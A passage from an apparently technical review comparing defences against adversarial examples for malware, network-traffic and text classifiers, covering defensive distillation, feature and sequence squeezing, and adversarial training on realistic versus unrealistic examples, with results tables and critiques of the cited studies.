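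Ensembles had done best in an earlier and much larger test. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, trained networks on the behaviour of more than 2.3 million Windows files. A majority vote among three or five networks resisted attack best, and distillation came second. But they counted successes after 20 changes to 50,000 features, or 0.04% of them, while JSMA in the later experiment could change 25 of 330, or nearly 8%. An ensemble may force an attacker to make more changes without stopping one who is able to make them.

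### Distillation on text

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested distillation on sorting news articles into four categories and on classifying Amazon film reviews as positive or negative. Their network represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The attack inserted, replaced or deleted words, using synonyms, common misspellings and words that occur in only one category. The ranges below cover distilled networks trained at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

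| | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, distilled | Attack success, ordinary network | Attack success, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |

On the reviews, distillation lowered accuracy by between 6 and 10.5 points and reduced the attack's success by at most 2.3 points. The attack needed slightly more changes per review, with the average rising from about 15 to between 17 and 19, but half of the successful attacks still needed no more than four. Soll and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made for the ordinary network on the distilled ones. On the news articles, these examples worked 32–34% of the time, compared with 37% on another ordinary network trained from scratch.

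Many of these texts would fail the checks on meaning that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one news item, a school's "debate team" became a "debate eventing", and in one review, a title screen that "is" all in Spanish became one that "excels" all in Spanish. So the success rates near 98% overstate how fragile the classifiers were. But both kinds of network faced the same loose attack, so the comparison between them is still valid, and it shows almost no benefit.

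Soll and colleagues suggest that distillation could not disrupt the way the attack on text used the gradient. The attack used it only to rank words by importance, whereas PGD needs a usable direction at every pixel. If distillation shrinks all the gradients together, the ranking hardly changes.

### Why distillation had seemed to work on images

Grosse and colleagues, who included two of distillation's inventors, had reported similarly disappointing results in June 2016. Against an attack that could add at most 20 features, distillation lowered the share of Android malware that escaped detection from about 64% to about 40%, but the detector also missed more unaltered malware. The corresponding figure for images was about 5%. They left the difference to later research.

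The next month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) offered an explanation. It reported that the image result was wrong because distillation had made the standard attack fail without making the network any harder to fool. During training, the softmax divides the scores by the temperature T, so the network can reach confident probabilities only by learning scores about T times as large. At a temperature of 100, the average total size of an image's scores rose from 5.8 to 482. The scores stay large when the temperature goes back to 1. If two of them differ by 400, the less likely class gets a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that depends on it stops.

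On handwritten digits, distillation had cut the success rate of the original attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and made two other small adjustments. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled networks.

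Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that month that the defence also stopped a faster, one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why that attack kept failing even after the correction, but in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) they used stronger attacks to fool distilled networks on every image they tried. This held for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, whether they limited the L0, L2 or L-infinity norm of the changes. Raising the temperature did not force them to make larger changes (the correlation was −0.05). They could also fool a distilled network without using its gradient, by giving it adversarial examples that an ordinary network got wrong with high confidence.

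Distillation therefore lost no protection when researchers applied it to apps and text, because it had given none on images. The partial gains on malware may have the same numerical cause as the early success on images. Grosse and colleagues chose each new feature by the gradient of the softmax output, and their attack stopped when no gradient was above zero. Stokes and colleagues also ranked features by the gradient of the output. Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that all the defences except adversarial training work less well on malware than on images, but that overstates how well distillation worked on images.

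### From fewer colours to fewer system calls

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. One method reduces the number of colours in an image. A pixel value normally takes one of 256 levels. With only 8 levels, each 32 wide, every value from 96 to 127 becomes the same. Changing a pixel from 100 to 108 has no effect, though changing one from 124 to 132 still does, because it crosses a boundary. The other method blurs the image slightly. The classifier runs on both the original and the squeezed image, and if its outputs differ a great deal, the defence reports an adversarial example.

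The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that reducing colours works better against L2 and L-infinity changes than against L0 changes, which alter a few pixels a lot, and that blurring helps against L0 changes. It adds that Xu and colleagues did not consider squeezing alone a reliable way to harden a classifier, so they turned to detection.

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) looked for a defence for API-call traces that would correspond to reducing the colours in an image. They ran Windows programs for two minutes each in a sandbox that recorded 314 types of call. Their classifier was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of what came before. It judged each trace in windows of 140 calls and classified the program as malicious if any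 window was malicious. The attacks could add up to 93 calls per window but could not remove or alter any. Without a defence, the attacks that used gradients succeeded almost every time.

The counterpart, sequence squeezing, merges calls that do similar things:

1. Give each type of call an embedding of 32 numbers, learned from the traces so that calls with similar uses lie close together.
2. Merge the two closest embeddings into a group and place the group at their average, weighted by the number of calls on each side. On a single axis, if a pair of calls centred at 1 merges with one call at 4, the new centre is 2.
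3. Repeat until 157 groups remain, half the original number.
4. Let the call nearest to each group's centre represent the whole group, and rewrite the trace using only these representatives. The existing classifier can read the result without retraining.
5. Run the classifier on both versions. If its confidence scores differ by more than 0.18, treat the program as malicious. This was the largest difference on any trace in the training set.

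If a program scored 0.10 for malware originally and 0.60 after squeezing, for example, the difference of 0.50 would give it away.

The groups mostly made sense. The method grouped GetUserNameA with GetUserNameW, two variants of one function, and socket with WSASocketA, which both open a network connection. When the number of groups was cut to a third, the method merged unrelated calls and the classifier lost 7% of its accuracy. When it was cut to two thirds, the defence caught 5% fewer adversarial examples.

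To explain why merging calls should help, Rosenberg and colleagues describe malware that uses HttpSendRequestW because detectors recognise HttpSendRequestA more readily. Squeezing turns both into the same call. That example substitutes one call for another, but the attacks in their experiment only added calls. Squeezing doesn't delete an added call, though it can replace it with another from the same group. The replacement may not have the exact effect on the classifier for which the attacker picked the original.

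Colour reduction merges neighbouring pixel values, which are similar by definition, whereas sequence squeezing merges API calls whose similarity is estimated from how programs use them. Rosenberg and colleagues expected sequence squeezing to suit text too, but left the experiment for later. The estimate would be riskier for text, because "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts and often have similar embeddings, so the method could merge words that a review classifier needs to tell apart.

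Using fewer features doesn't in itself protect a detector, either. When Grosse and colleagues trained their app detector on fewer features, the attack usually became easier, and in the worst case its success rate rose from about 62% to 99%. Each remaining feature mattered more, so the attacker gained more by changing it. But Podschwadt and Takabi's detector for a larger collection of apps used only 500 features, and JSMA succeeded against it only 33% of the time. They thought the feature selection might be the reason. The networks also differed in other ways, so the two results don't settle whether fewer features help.

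### Other defences for program traces

Rosenberg and colleagues compared squeezing with five other defences, most of which they also had to rebuild.

Defense-GAN, an image defence, trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce images that resemble its training data. It then classifies the generated image closest to the input instead of the input itself, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. (Newer defences of this type use diffusion models.) An image GAN learns by making tiny adjustments to pixel values, but API calls can't be adjusted that way. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used GANs designed for sequences, one trained on harmless traces and one on malicious ones. Each generated 200 traces, and the classifier labelled whichever of the 400 was nearest to the input. The generators were poor, and some of their traces were just a single call repeated.

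The nearest-neighbour defence drops the generator and uses the training trace most similar to the input. The best of the simpler ensembles had nine networks, each reading a stretch of the trace that started ten calls after the previous network's. A burst of added calls should disturb only some of the networks.

Adversarial signatures rely on dependencies between a program's calls. For example, a program closes a network connection only after opening it. The defender collects adversarial examples and harmless traces, then looks for sequences of five consecutive calls that occur only in the adversarial ones. The defender classifies any program with at least one of these sequences as malicious.

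For adversarial training, Rosenberg and colleagues replaced 14,000 ordinary malicious traces in the training set with 14,000 adversarial examples they had generated. They left out randomized smoothing because they thought its guarantee, which used the L2 norm, made little sense for sequences. Later work on deleted bytes reversed that judgement.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples each defence caught and the classifier's accuracy on unaltered programs, which was 91.8% without a defence. White-box attackers can see inside the classifier, while black-box attackers have to build an imitation of it and attack that. The adaptive attacks are also white-box.

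| Defence | White-box | Black-box | Adaptive | Accuracy, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0 | 48.6 | 38.8 | 90.8 |
| GANs for sequences | 50.5 | 57.4 | 13.2 | 64.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.8 | 56.1 | 11.7 | 87.9 |
| Ensemble with shifted windows | 86.3 | 56.8 | 22.7 | 92.3 |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.4 | 75.4 | 11.7 | 91.8 |
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 91.8 |

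The 87% for squeezing is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a determined opponent, because the ordinary white-box attack was not the strongest available. An attacker who can see inside the classifier can also use the black-box method, so they should do at least as well as one who can't. Here the white-box attack did much worse than the black-box one. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples made on an imitation of the classifier are of a different kind.

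Squeezing did best against the adaptive attack, catching 39%. The attacker in this test used only calls that squeezing does not change and was limited to ten rounds, so one with more rounds might do better. The nearest-neighbour defence fell from 89% to 12%. It relies on an altered trace staying close to the original, and an attacker who knows this can add more calls.

Researchers had already published adaptive attacks on the image versions of squeezing and Defense-GAN, and on detectors that look for statistical anomalies. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such attacks are harder in security, where inputs vary in length and every change has to keep the malware working. Their figures give this argument only modest support. They also argue that a partial defence is worthwhile against an attacker who needs one specific program to get through, such as malware written for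 a particular target. It offers much less against an attacker who has many malware programs and needs only one of them to succeed, a case they consider less realistic.

Adversarial training may still work on traces, despite the 11% result. Mądry's version searches for new adversarial examples whenever the model changes, so the model trains against attacks on its current weaknesses. Rosenberg and colleagues made one batch of examples beforehand, and the adaptive attacker then searched for new weaknesses in the finished model. Podschwadt and Takabi used the min-max formula and had better results, but the two studies' data and attacks differed so much that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the training method.

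Defense-GAN kept good accuracy on unaltered images, but the version for program traces dropped to 65% on unaltered traces because generators of call sequences were much worse than image generators.

### Bit-depth reduction for malware features

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, November 2025) applied colour reduction to malware again, this time almost unchanged, using the EMBER dataset. EMBER, a large collection of Windows programs, describes each file with 2,381 numbers, including counts of byte values, file sizes and imported functions. Unlike types of API call, these numbers have an order, so a defender can round them.

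Their defence rounds more coarsely when the classifier is less certain. It runs the classifier ten times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A confident result leaves the features at 8 bits, a doubtful one reduces them to 6, and a very doubtful one to 4. With b bits, the permitted values are the multiples of a step s, and the defence moves each feature value x to the nearest of them:

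$$x \;\mapsto\; s \cdot \text{round}(x/s), \qquad s = 2^{8-b}$$

Rounding to 4 bits always gives a multiple of 16, so 100 and 103 both become 96. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's claim that changes smaller than 8 have no effect at this setting is true only of a value in the middle of its interval. A change of 2, from 103 to 105, moves the result from 96 to 112, so rounding gives no certificate of robustness.

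In uncertain cases, a second classifier also uses simpler properties of the file, and the defence combines the two classifiers' results. The table shows the average success rate over several attacks and the amount of computation relative to an undefended classifier.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy, unaltered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 91.4% | 1× |
| Ordinary feature squeezing | 58.2% | 90.9% | 1.3× |
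| Adaptive rounding alone | 44.5% | 90.8% | 1.3× |
| Second classifier alone | 42.1% | 91.2% | 1.4× |
| Both together | 34.4% | 91.0% | 1.76× |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 90.8% | 10× |

Rounding that depends on confidence did better than ordinary squeezing with the same computing power, and the full defence came within six points of adversarial training with less than a fifth of the computing power. If the robustness is real, the savings would be useful to a company that scans millions of files a day.

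The defence faced one adaptive attack, which treated the rounding step as if it passed gradients through unchanged and averaged over the random parts of the classifier. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than two attacks without these adjustments, Carlini and Wagner's (37.2%) and PGD (35.2%). An attack built for a defence should do at least as well as attacks that ignore it, and this one was also limited to 50 queries per file, so it was probably too weak to show what an informed attacker could do. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take the similar success rates as a sign of genuine robustness, but they also describe the changing precision as a moving target that complicates gradient attacks, and a similar effect made distillation look strong. Two attacks that need no gradients succeeded less often, at 24.3% and 18.7%, which is some evidence that the defence does more than hinder gradient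 attacks, but their queries were also limited.

Most of the attacks changed the feature values directly, within a norm limit, without building a program that had those values. In a separate test meant to keep the malware functional, 24.9% of attacks succeeded. That test checked the file's structure, sections, table of imported functions and entropy (how random the bytes look), which is weaker evidence that a program works than running it.

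## Adversarial training on unrealistic examples: text, network traffic and malware compared

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and the fastest methods generate them without checking whether they could exist. PGD can calculate a new set of malware features in two milliseconds, but usually no working program has those features. Pierazzi and colleagues thought that training on such vectors might still be useful. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by training models on quickly generated, unrealistic examples and then attacking them with realistic ones. The training worked fully on network traffic, partly on text and hardly at all on Windows malware.

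Training on unrealistic examples would save a lot of time if it worked in all three domains. Realistic examples took about four to five times as long to make as unrealistic ones on text, eight times as long on network traffic, and 22,650 times as long on malware. AIMED, the realistic attack in the malware test, alters a program file and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still works, which takes 45.3 seconds per example on average. A set of 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD, the unrealistic attack. A realistic attack also takes more work to design, because someone has to work out which changes a Windows program will survive, whereas PGD comes with standard software libraries.

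### Results in three domains

The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attack in each domain, in per cent.

| Data | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets (Tweet Offensive) | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles (AG News) | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
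| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, substitutes synonyms and produced "faintly executed comedy". Automatic spelling correction removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are loose, because anyone can post a misspelled tweet, so DeepWordBug's examples do exist in problem space, and human readers often judge that TextFooler's synonyms change the meaning.

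Training on misspellings gave some protection against synonym substitutions, but much less than training on synonyms did. Training on TextFooler's synonym substitutions also protected against PWWS, another synonym attack. On the tweets, it raised robust accuracy against PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0%, compared with 28.0% after training on misspellings. Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell by about four points after training on misspellings and three after training on synonyms. The experiment did not include small changes to word vectors that correspond to no actual word, which also take little compute to generate.

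The traffic detector uses statistics about network connections to find botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. These statistics depend on each other. For example, ten connections that average 500 bytes must total 5,000 bytes. PGD changes each number separately, so it might produce 10.3 connections with an average of 480 bytes and a total of 5,100. All of the PGD examples broke at least one such rule. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related numbers together, and all of its examples satisfied the rules.

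PGD training nevertheless stopped every FENCE example on all three sets of traffic. It also reduced ordinary detection less than training on FENCE examples did. On the Virut data, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of detection on which guessing scores 50, was 80.0 without a defence, 78.8 after PGD training and 71.9 after FENCE training. The perfect score against FENCE may overstate the protection, because FENCE uses the model's gradients and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not try an attack that works without them. On images, broken gradients had produced similar scores.

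The malware detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it used 24,222 features of each file. PGD training improved its robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about six of the 1,069 test files. The researchers also tried MoEvA2, which searches for feature changes that obey a list of rules about Windows files. All of its examples satisfied the rules, but training on them lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.8%. A working program has to satisfy the rules, but a file that satisfies them may still not work, and obeying them didn't make the examples resemble AIMED's.

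Using more unrealistic examples did not close the gap on text or malware. On text, the researchers extended training on misspellings from five passes through the data to 20, and on malware they raised the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000. They did not run this test on traffic, where PGD had already succeeded.

### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack move an input. If a and b are the changes that an unrealistic and a realistic attack make to the same input x, their cosine similarity is

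$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For size, the researchers divided the distance an attack moves an input by the distance to the nearest original example of the class the attacker wants:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here x̂ is the altered input and xⁿⁿ is that nearest example, which the model must classify correctly.

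A detector with two features shows why both measures could matter. Suppose it gives each program the label of the closest program in its training set. The set contains malware at (0, 0) and a harmless program at (20, 0). A realistic attack can raise only the first feature, and moves the malware to (13, 0). This point is 7 from the harmless program and 13 from the original malware, so the detector labels it harmless. The attack's aggressiveness is 13/20, or 0.65. The defender now adds one unrealistic example to the training set, labelled as malware.

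| Added example | Cosine with the attack | Aggressiveness | Distance from (13, 0) | Attack caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.1 | Yes |
| (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 14.4 | No |
| (1.2, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 11.8 | No |

Only the example at (12, 5) is closer to the altered malware than the harmless program is. Adding a thousand more points around (5, 12) would change nothing, so a larger budget does not always help.

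The malware result is consistent with this explanation. The cosine similarity between PGD's changes and AIMED's averaged 0.39, while the corresponding similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for network traffic and about 0.9 for text. The aggressiveness of the malware changes also differed, at 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED.

This explanation fits the Neris traffic less well. PGD's changes there were a quarter as large as FENCE's (0.12 against 0.49), though the paper describes the sizes as similar, yet PGD training gave full protection. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which may explain the success better. If most of the model's weakness lay in that one feature, any training that corrected it would have worked.

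On text, Dyrmishi and colleagues point to the spread of the examples to explain why misspellings protected so much less than synonyms. Direction and size can't explain the gap, because the two attacks were nearly equal on both. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's synonym examples were 72% more dispersed than DeepWordBug's misspellings, so they covered more of the region where the model makes mistakes. But for inoffensive tweets the difference was only 6%.

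The similarities are also measured in different places. For traffic and malware, the researchers compared the features that the model reads. For text, they used the model's last internal layer, where a successful attack has to move a sentence towards the opposite class, so two successful attacks will tend to move sentences in similar directions. One of the malware figures must be wrong, because the table gives MoEvA2's aggressiveness a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629, which is impossible for a few thousand non-negative values.

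### Differences besides the domain

The experiments differed in the model and the training method as well as the domain. The traffic detector was a neural network, and the researchers ran PGD against it throughout training, generating new examples as the network changed. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so they ran PGD on a separate neural network and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data in one batch. The forest may already correctly classify examples that fool the network, in which case training on them improves it very little.

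MoEvA2 provides a partial check because it needs no gradients and can attack a forest directly, and training on its examples also failed. But the study didn't train a neural malware detector with PGD, or a random forest on botnet traffic, so the results don't show that malware itself is the reason for the failure. The 95.2% for realistic training is also limited evidence, because the final test used AIMED again.

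### Training an antivirus model on feasible changes

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by using the same neural model for both kinds of training. The model is part of a commercial antivirus product. Its input is a sandbox report on a running program, including the files the program opened, the commands it executed and the API calls it looked up.

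They first listed what an attacker could change in such a report without rewriting the program's source code. The attacker can add entries of every type, because a program can do extra things. The attacker can rename files and most other items, but not API calls, and cannot remove anything. A new name must replace the old one everywhere, so if the malware writes a file called "malicious.exe" and later runs it, both entries must change.

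Training then alternated between attacking the model and retraining it for 15 rounds. In each round, a new agent learned by trial and error which of these changes made the model accept malware. The researchers then added the altered reports to the training data with their correct labels and retrained the model. For the final test, they trained another agent against the finished model and used reports that neither the agent nor the model had seen. The table gives this agent's success rate when it could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes. An average report has about 1,000 entries.

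| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy, unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based adversarial training again did little for malware detection, this time with a neural network. The earlier failure is therefore less likely to be due to the random forest, which has no gradients.

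The researchers made training practical by editing the reports instead of the programs. Editing the reports took 45 hours, whereas they estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment. Defenders can train on edited reports because, unlike attackers, they don't need a working program, only the features that one would produce. This depends on the editing rules being right. The researchers tested the rules by changing the behaviour of a handful of programs as they ran, and found that the malware still functioned.

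They also offer a theorem that if the attacker gets a reward of 1 for each program that gets through and 0 for each that doesn't, the model is robust with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker's average reward is 1 − p. If that attacker got 16 of 1,000 programs through, p would be 0.984. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it gives no way of finding the best possible attacker. A trained agent may miss changes that a better one would find, so its failures are evidence of robustness but don't certify it. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without an internet connection.

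### Useful examples that don't run

Realistic examples are harder to make when the detector reads a program's raw bytes. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) defended such a detector against three kinds of change: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving blocks of instructions and filling the gaps, and adding bytes at the end of the file. With earlier software, one pass through the training data using instruction replacements would have taken about 31 years. Weaker attacks, faster code and more than 140 parallel processes reduced a pass to between one and ten days.

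When training and testing used the same kind of change, the attack success rate fell from 26% to 6% for replaced instructions, from 90% to 5% for moved blocks and from 84% to 30% for added bytes. Training on working files with random changes of the same types barely helped. These files were just as realistic, but their changes weren't chosen to fool the model, so a useful training example has to expose a weakness in the model as well as being realistic. Random block moves reduced the attack success rate only from 90% to 78%, and random instruction replacements had no effect.

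A year later, much of the same team found that the altered files used for training don't have to work as programs. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) overwrote the bytes that most affected the model's output with misleading values, which usually breaks the program. An earlier version of this method scattered the altered bytes through the file. The new version groups them into one to five continuous blocks, because two of the three real attacks also insert bytes in continuous blocks. The table compares the best model from each method. Its second column gives the success rate of the strongest attack, and the third gives the share of ordinary malware caught when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files.

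| Training examples | Strongest attack | Malware caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | – |
| Working files, all three kinds of change | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Broken files, scattered bytes | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| Broken files, bytes in blocks | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on broken files gave better protection than training on working ones and took about 6% of the computing time. This is the strongest evidence that whether an example runs matters less than how closely it resembles a real attack, much as Dyrmishi and colleagues had proposed. However, the researchers made other improvements besides grouping the bytes. They hid random parts of the input during training, used fewer altered files at a time and trained for longer. They also chose the best of 375 models by its results on the same 100 malicious files used to score it, so the 17% figure probably makes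 the model look slightly better than it is.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Training on one realistic attack doesn't necessarily protect against another. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android malware detectors with two attacks that add code from harmless apps. Both attacks had access to the detector's internals and the same 3,143 pieces of code. One, built by Pierazzi and colleagues, always picks the piece that helps most at that moment. The other, REPLICANT, learns a strategy by trial and error, and the training data also included the many different attempts it made while learning.

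Detectors trained on the first attack accepted an average of 35.6% of its altered apps and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. Training on REPLICANT's examples reduced these figures to 16.3% and 9.9%. The contrast was sharpest for the random forest. After training on the first attack, it accepted 7.8% of that attack's apps but 77.4% of REPLICANT's, and training on REPLICANT's examples reduced the latter figure to 1.9%. The forest that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on AIMED might therefore do much worse than 95.2% against a different realistic attack.

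Even varied training failed when the attacker had code pieces that the defender hadn't trained on. In a further experiment, the defender trained on REPLICANT examples built from only half of the code pieces. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, and one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports a similar limit for a detector that reads programs as images, where training didn't protect against changes larger than those it used.

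The defence also has to keep up with new malware. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month over three years, and tested them against attackers that had learned their strategy before the updates began. When the updates contained only ordinary apps, the attackers' success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new adversarial examples each month kept it at 0.6% and barely changed detection of ordinary malware. The test doesn't show how the detectors would fare against attackers that adapted to the updates.

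In the first month, training on REPLICANT's examples lowered the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8. McFadden and colleagues worked out each code piece's effect on the features in advance instead of rebuilding and running every altered app. *DroidBreaker* describes keeping such apps functional as "far from being solved", so some of the attacks counted as realistic here might not produce a working app.

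## A malware detector that reads programs as images

Most image defences need rebuilding before they work on malware. However, some malware detectors turn each file into a picture and classify it with an image network, so PGD training can be applied to them without modification. Li, Akil and Bertino tested one of these detectors in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026). Training on small pixel changes protected the detector well against those changes, but not reliably against programs that had been altered and still worked.

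### From bytes to pixels

Every byte in a file is a number from 0 to 255, the same range as the brightness of a pixel in a greyscale image. The detector treats each byte as one pixel and lays the pixels out row by row. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) describes the procedure for the same collection of malware. Larger files get wider rows, and the software then resizes every image to 56 by 56 pixels. This leaves 3,136 pixels, so each one blends more than 300 bytes of a one-megabyte file.

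The classifier is built on ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. ResNet-18 converts the picture into 512 features, which a smaller network uses to classify the file as malicious or benign.

In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) designed the original detector to use control-flow graphs instead of images. These graphs record the order in which a program's blocks of instructions can run. In their tests, a version that used images was up to 8 percentage points less accurate. The 2026 study therefore tested a form of input that suits image defences but isn't the best for finding malware.

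### Monthly adaptation to new malware

Malware changes quickly. In the 2024 data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. The detector, AdvDA, therefore retrains every month on older files, including malware from March to May, and on 500 labelled files from the current month. Li, Akil and Bertino tested each retrained version on the following month's malware, for five test months from August to December.

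Simply adding the new files to the training data works poorly when there are so few of them. A network can also learn shortcuts from old malware that fail on new malware. For example, some disguised malware consists largely of directives that reserve storage space. A network trained on it may rely on those directives to identify malware and miss new malware that contains few of them.

AdvDA discourages such shortcuts with a second network, the discriminator, which looks at the features and guesses whether a file is old or new. The main network learns to classify files correctly while making the discriminator fail:

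$$\min_{g,f}\; L(f(g(X_S)), Y_S) + \lambda_1 L(f(g(X_T)), Y_T) + \lambda_2\,\Omega(X_S, X_T, g)$$

Here g produces the features and f classifies them. X_S and Y_S are the old files and their labels, and X_T and Y_T are the new ones. The first two terms are the classification losses on old and new files, and Ω measures how well the best discriminator can tell old files from new ones. Ω is 0 if the discriminator is always right and confident, and about −1.39 if it can only guess. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.5 and 0.02.

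### Pixel changes and program changes in training

The pixel-level training comes from an image defence for a similar situation. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, wanted a model to learn from labelled pictures of one kind, such as drawings, and withstand attacks on another kind, such as photographs. They proved an upper limit on the model's error on attacked new pictures. Apart from an allowance for sample size, it is the sum of three quantities:

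- the model's error on the old pictures
- the difference between the old pictures and altered versions of the new ones
- twice the error that the best single classifier would make on both groups.

The limit takes the worst case over all allowed changes. The proof holds for any set of allowed changes, including changes to programs, but training needs a way to search that set. For images, Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD).

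Li, Akil and Bertino kept AdvDA's formula but replaced X_S and X_T with altered files. In their pixel-level versions, they always altered the new files. They either left the old files unchanged, altered them to raise the classification loss, or altered them to change the model's output as much as possible. They used each of these three options with limits of 2/255 and 8/255, which made six configurations.

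Program-level training used MalGuise, an attack from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. MalGuise changes the control flow of a Windows program and adds instructions that have no effect, so the program should behave as before. The file could grow by at most 5%. One configuration used altered versions of only the new malware, and another used altered versions of both old and new malware. Including the undefended detector, there were nine configurations in total.

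Li, Akil and Bertino set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files, and attacked only malware that all nine configurations caught when it was unaltered. This tests every configuration on the same files, but the test sets contain only 54 to 541 files. In the smallest set, one file changes the attack success rate by almost two percentage points. Because even the weakest configuration caught these files, they are probably easier to detect than most malware.

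### Results against matching attacks

The table gives averages over the five months and three thresholds. The pixel attack uses the same limit as the training. Models without pixel-level training failed completely at both limits.

| Training | Success of pixel attack | Success of program attack | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
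| Pixels, 2/255, new files | 28.6% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Pixels, 2/255, old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Pixels, 8/255, new files | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Pixels, 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Programs, new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Programs, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The rows for old and new files show the version that raises the classification loss. The version that changes the model's output gave similar results, with pixel attacks succeeding 3.7% and 15.6% of the time.

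Pixel-level training worked much better when it included altered old files. Wang and colleagues had found that this choice changed average robust accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than two points. A likely reason is that the malware detector had only 500 new files each month, so most of its training data was old.

The protection also depended on the size of the change. Models trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255 failed between 76% and almost 100% of the time. The test attack ran PGD for 20 steps, compared with five in training, but the researchers didn't use a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack, so the 3.2% could be too favourable.

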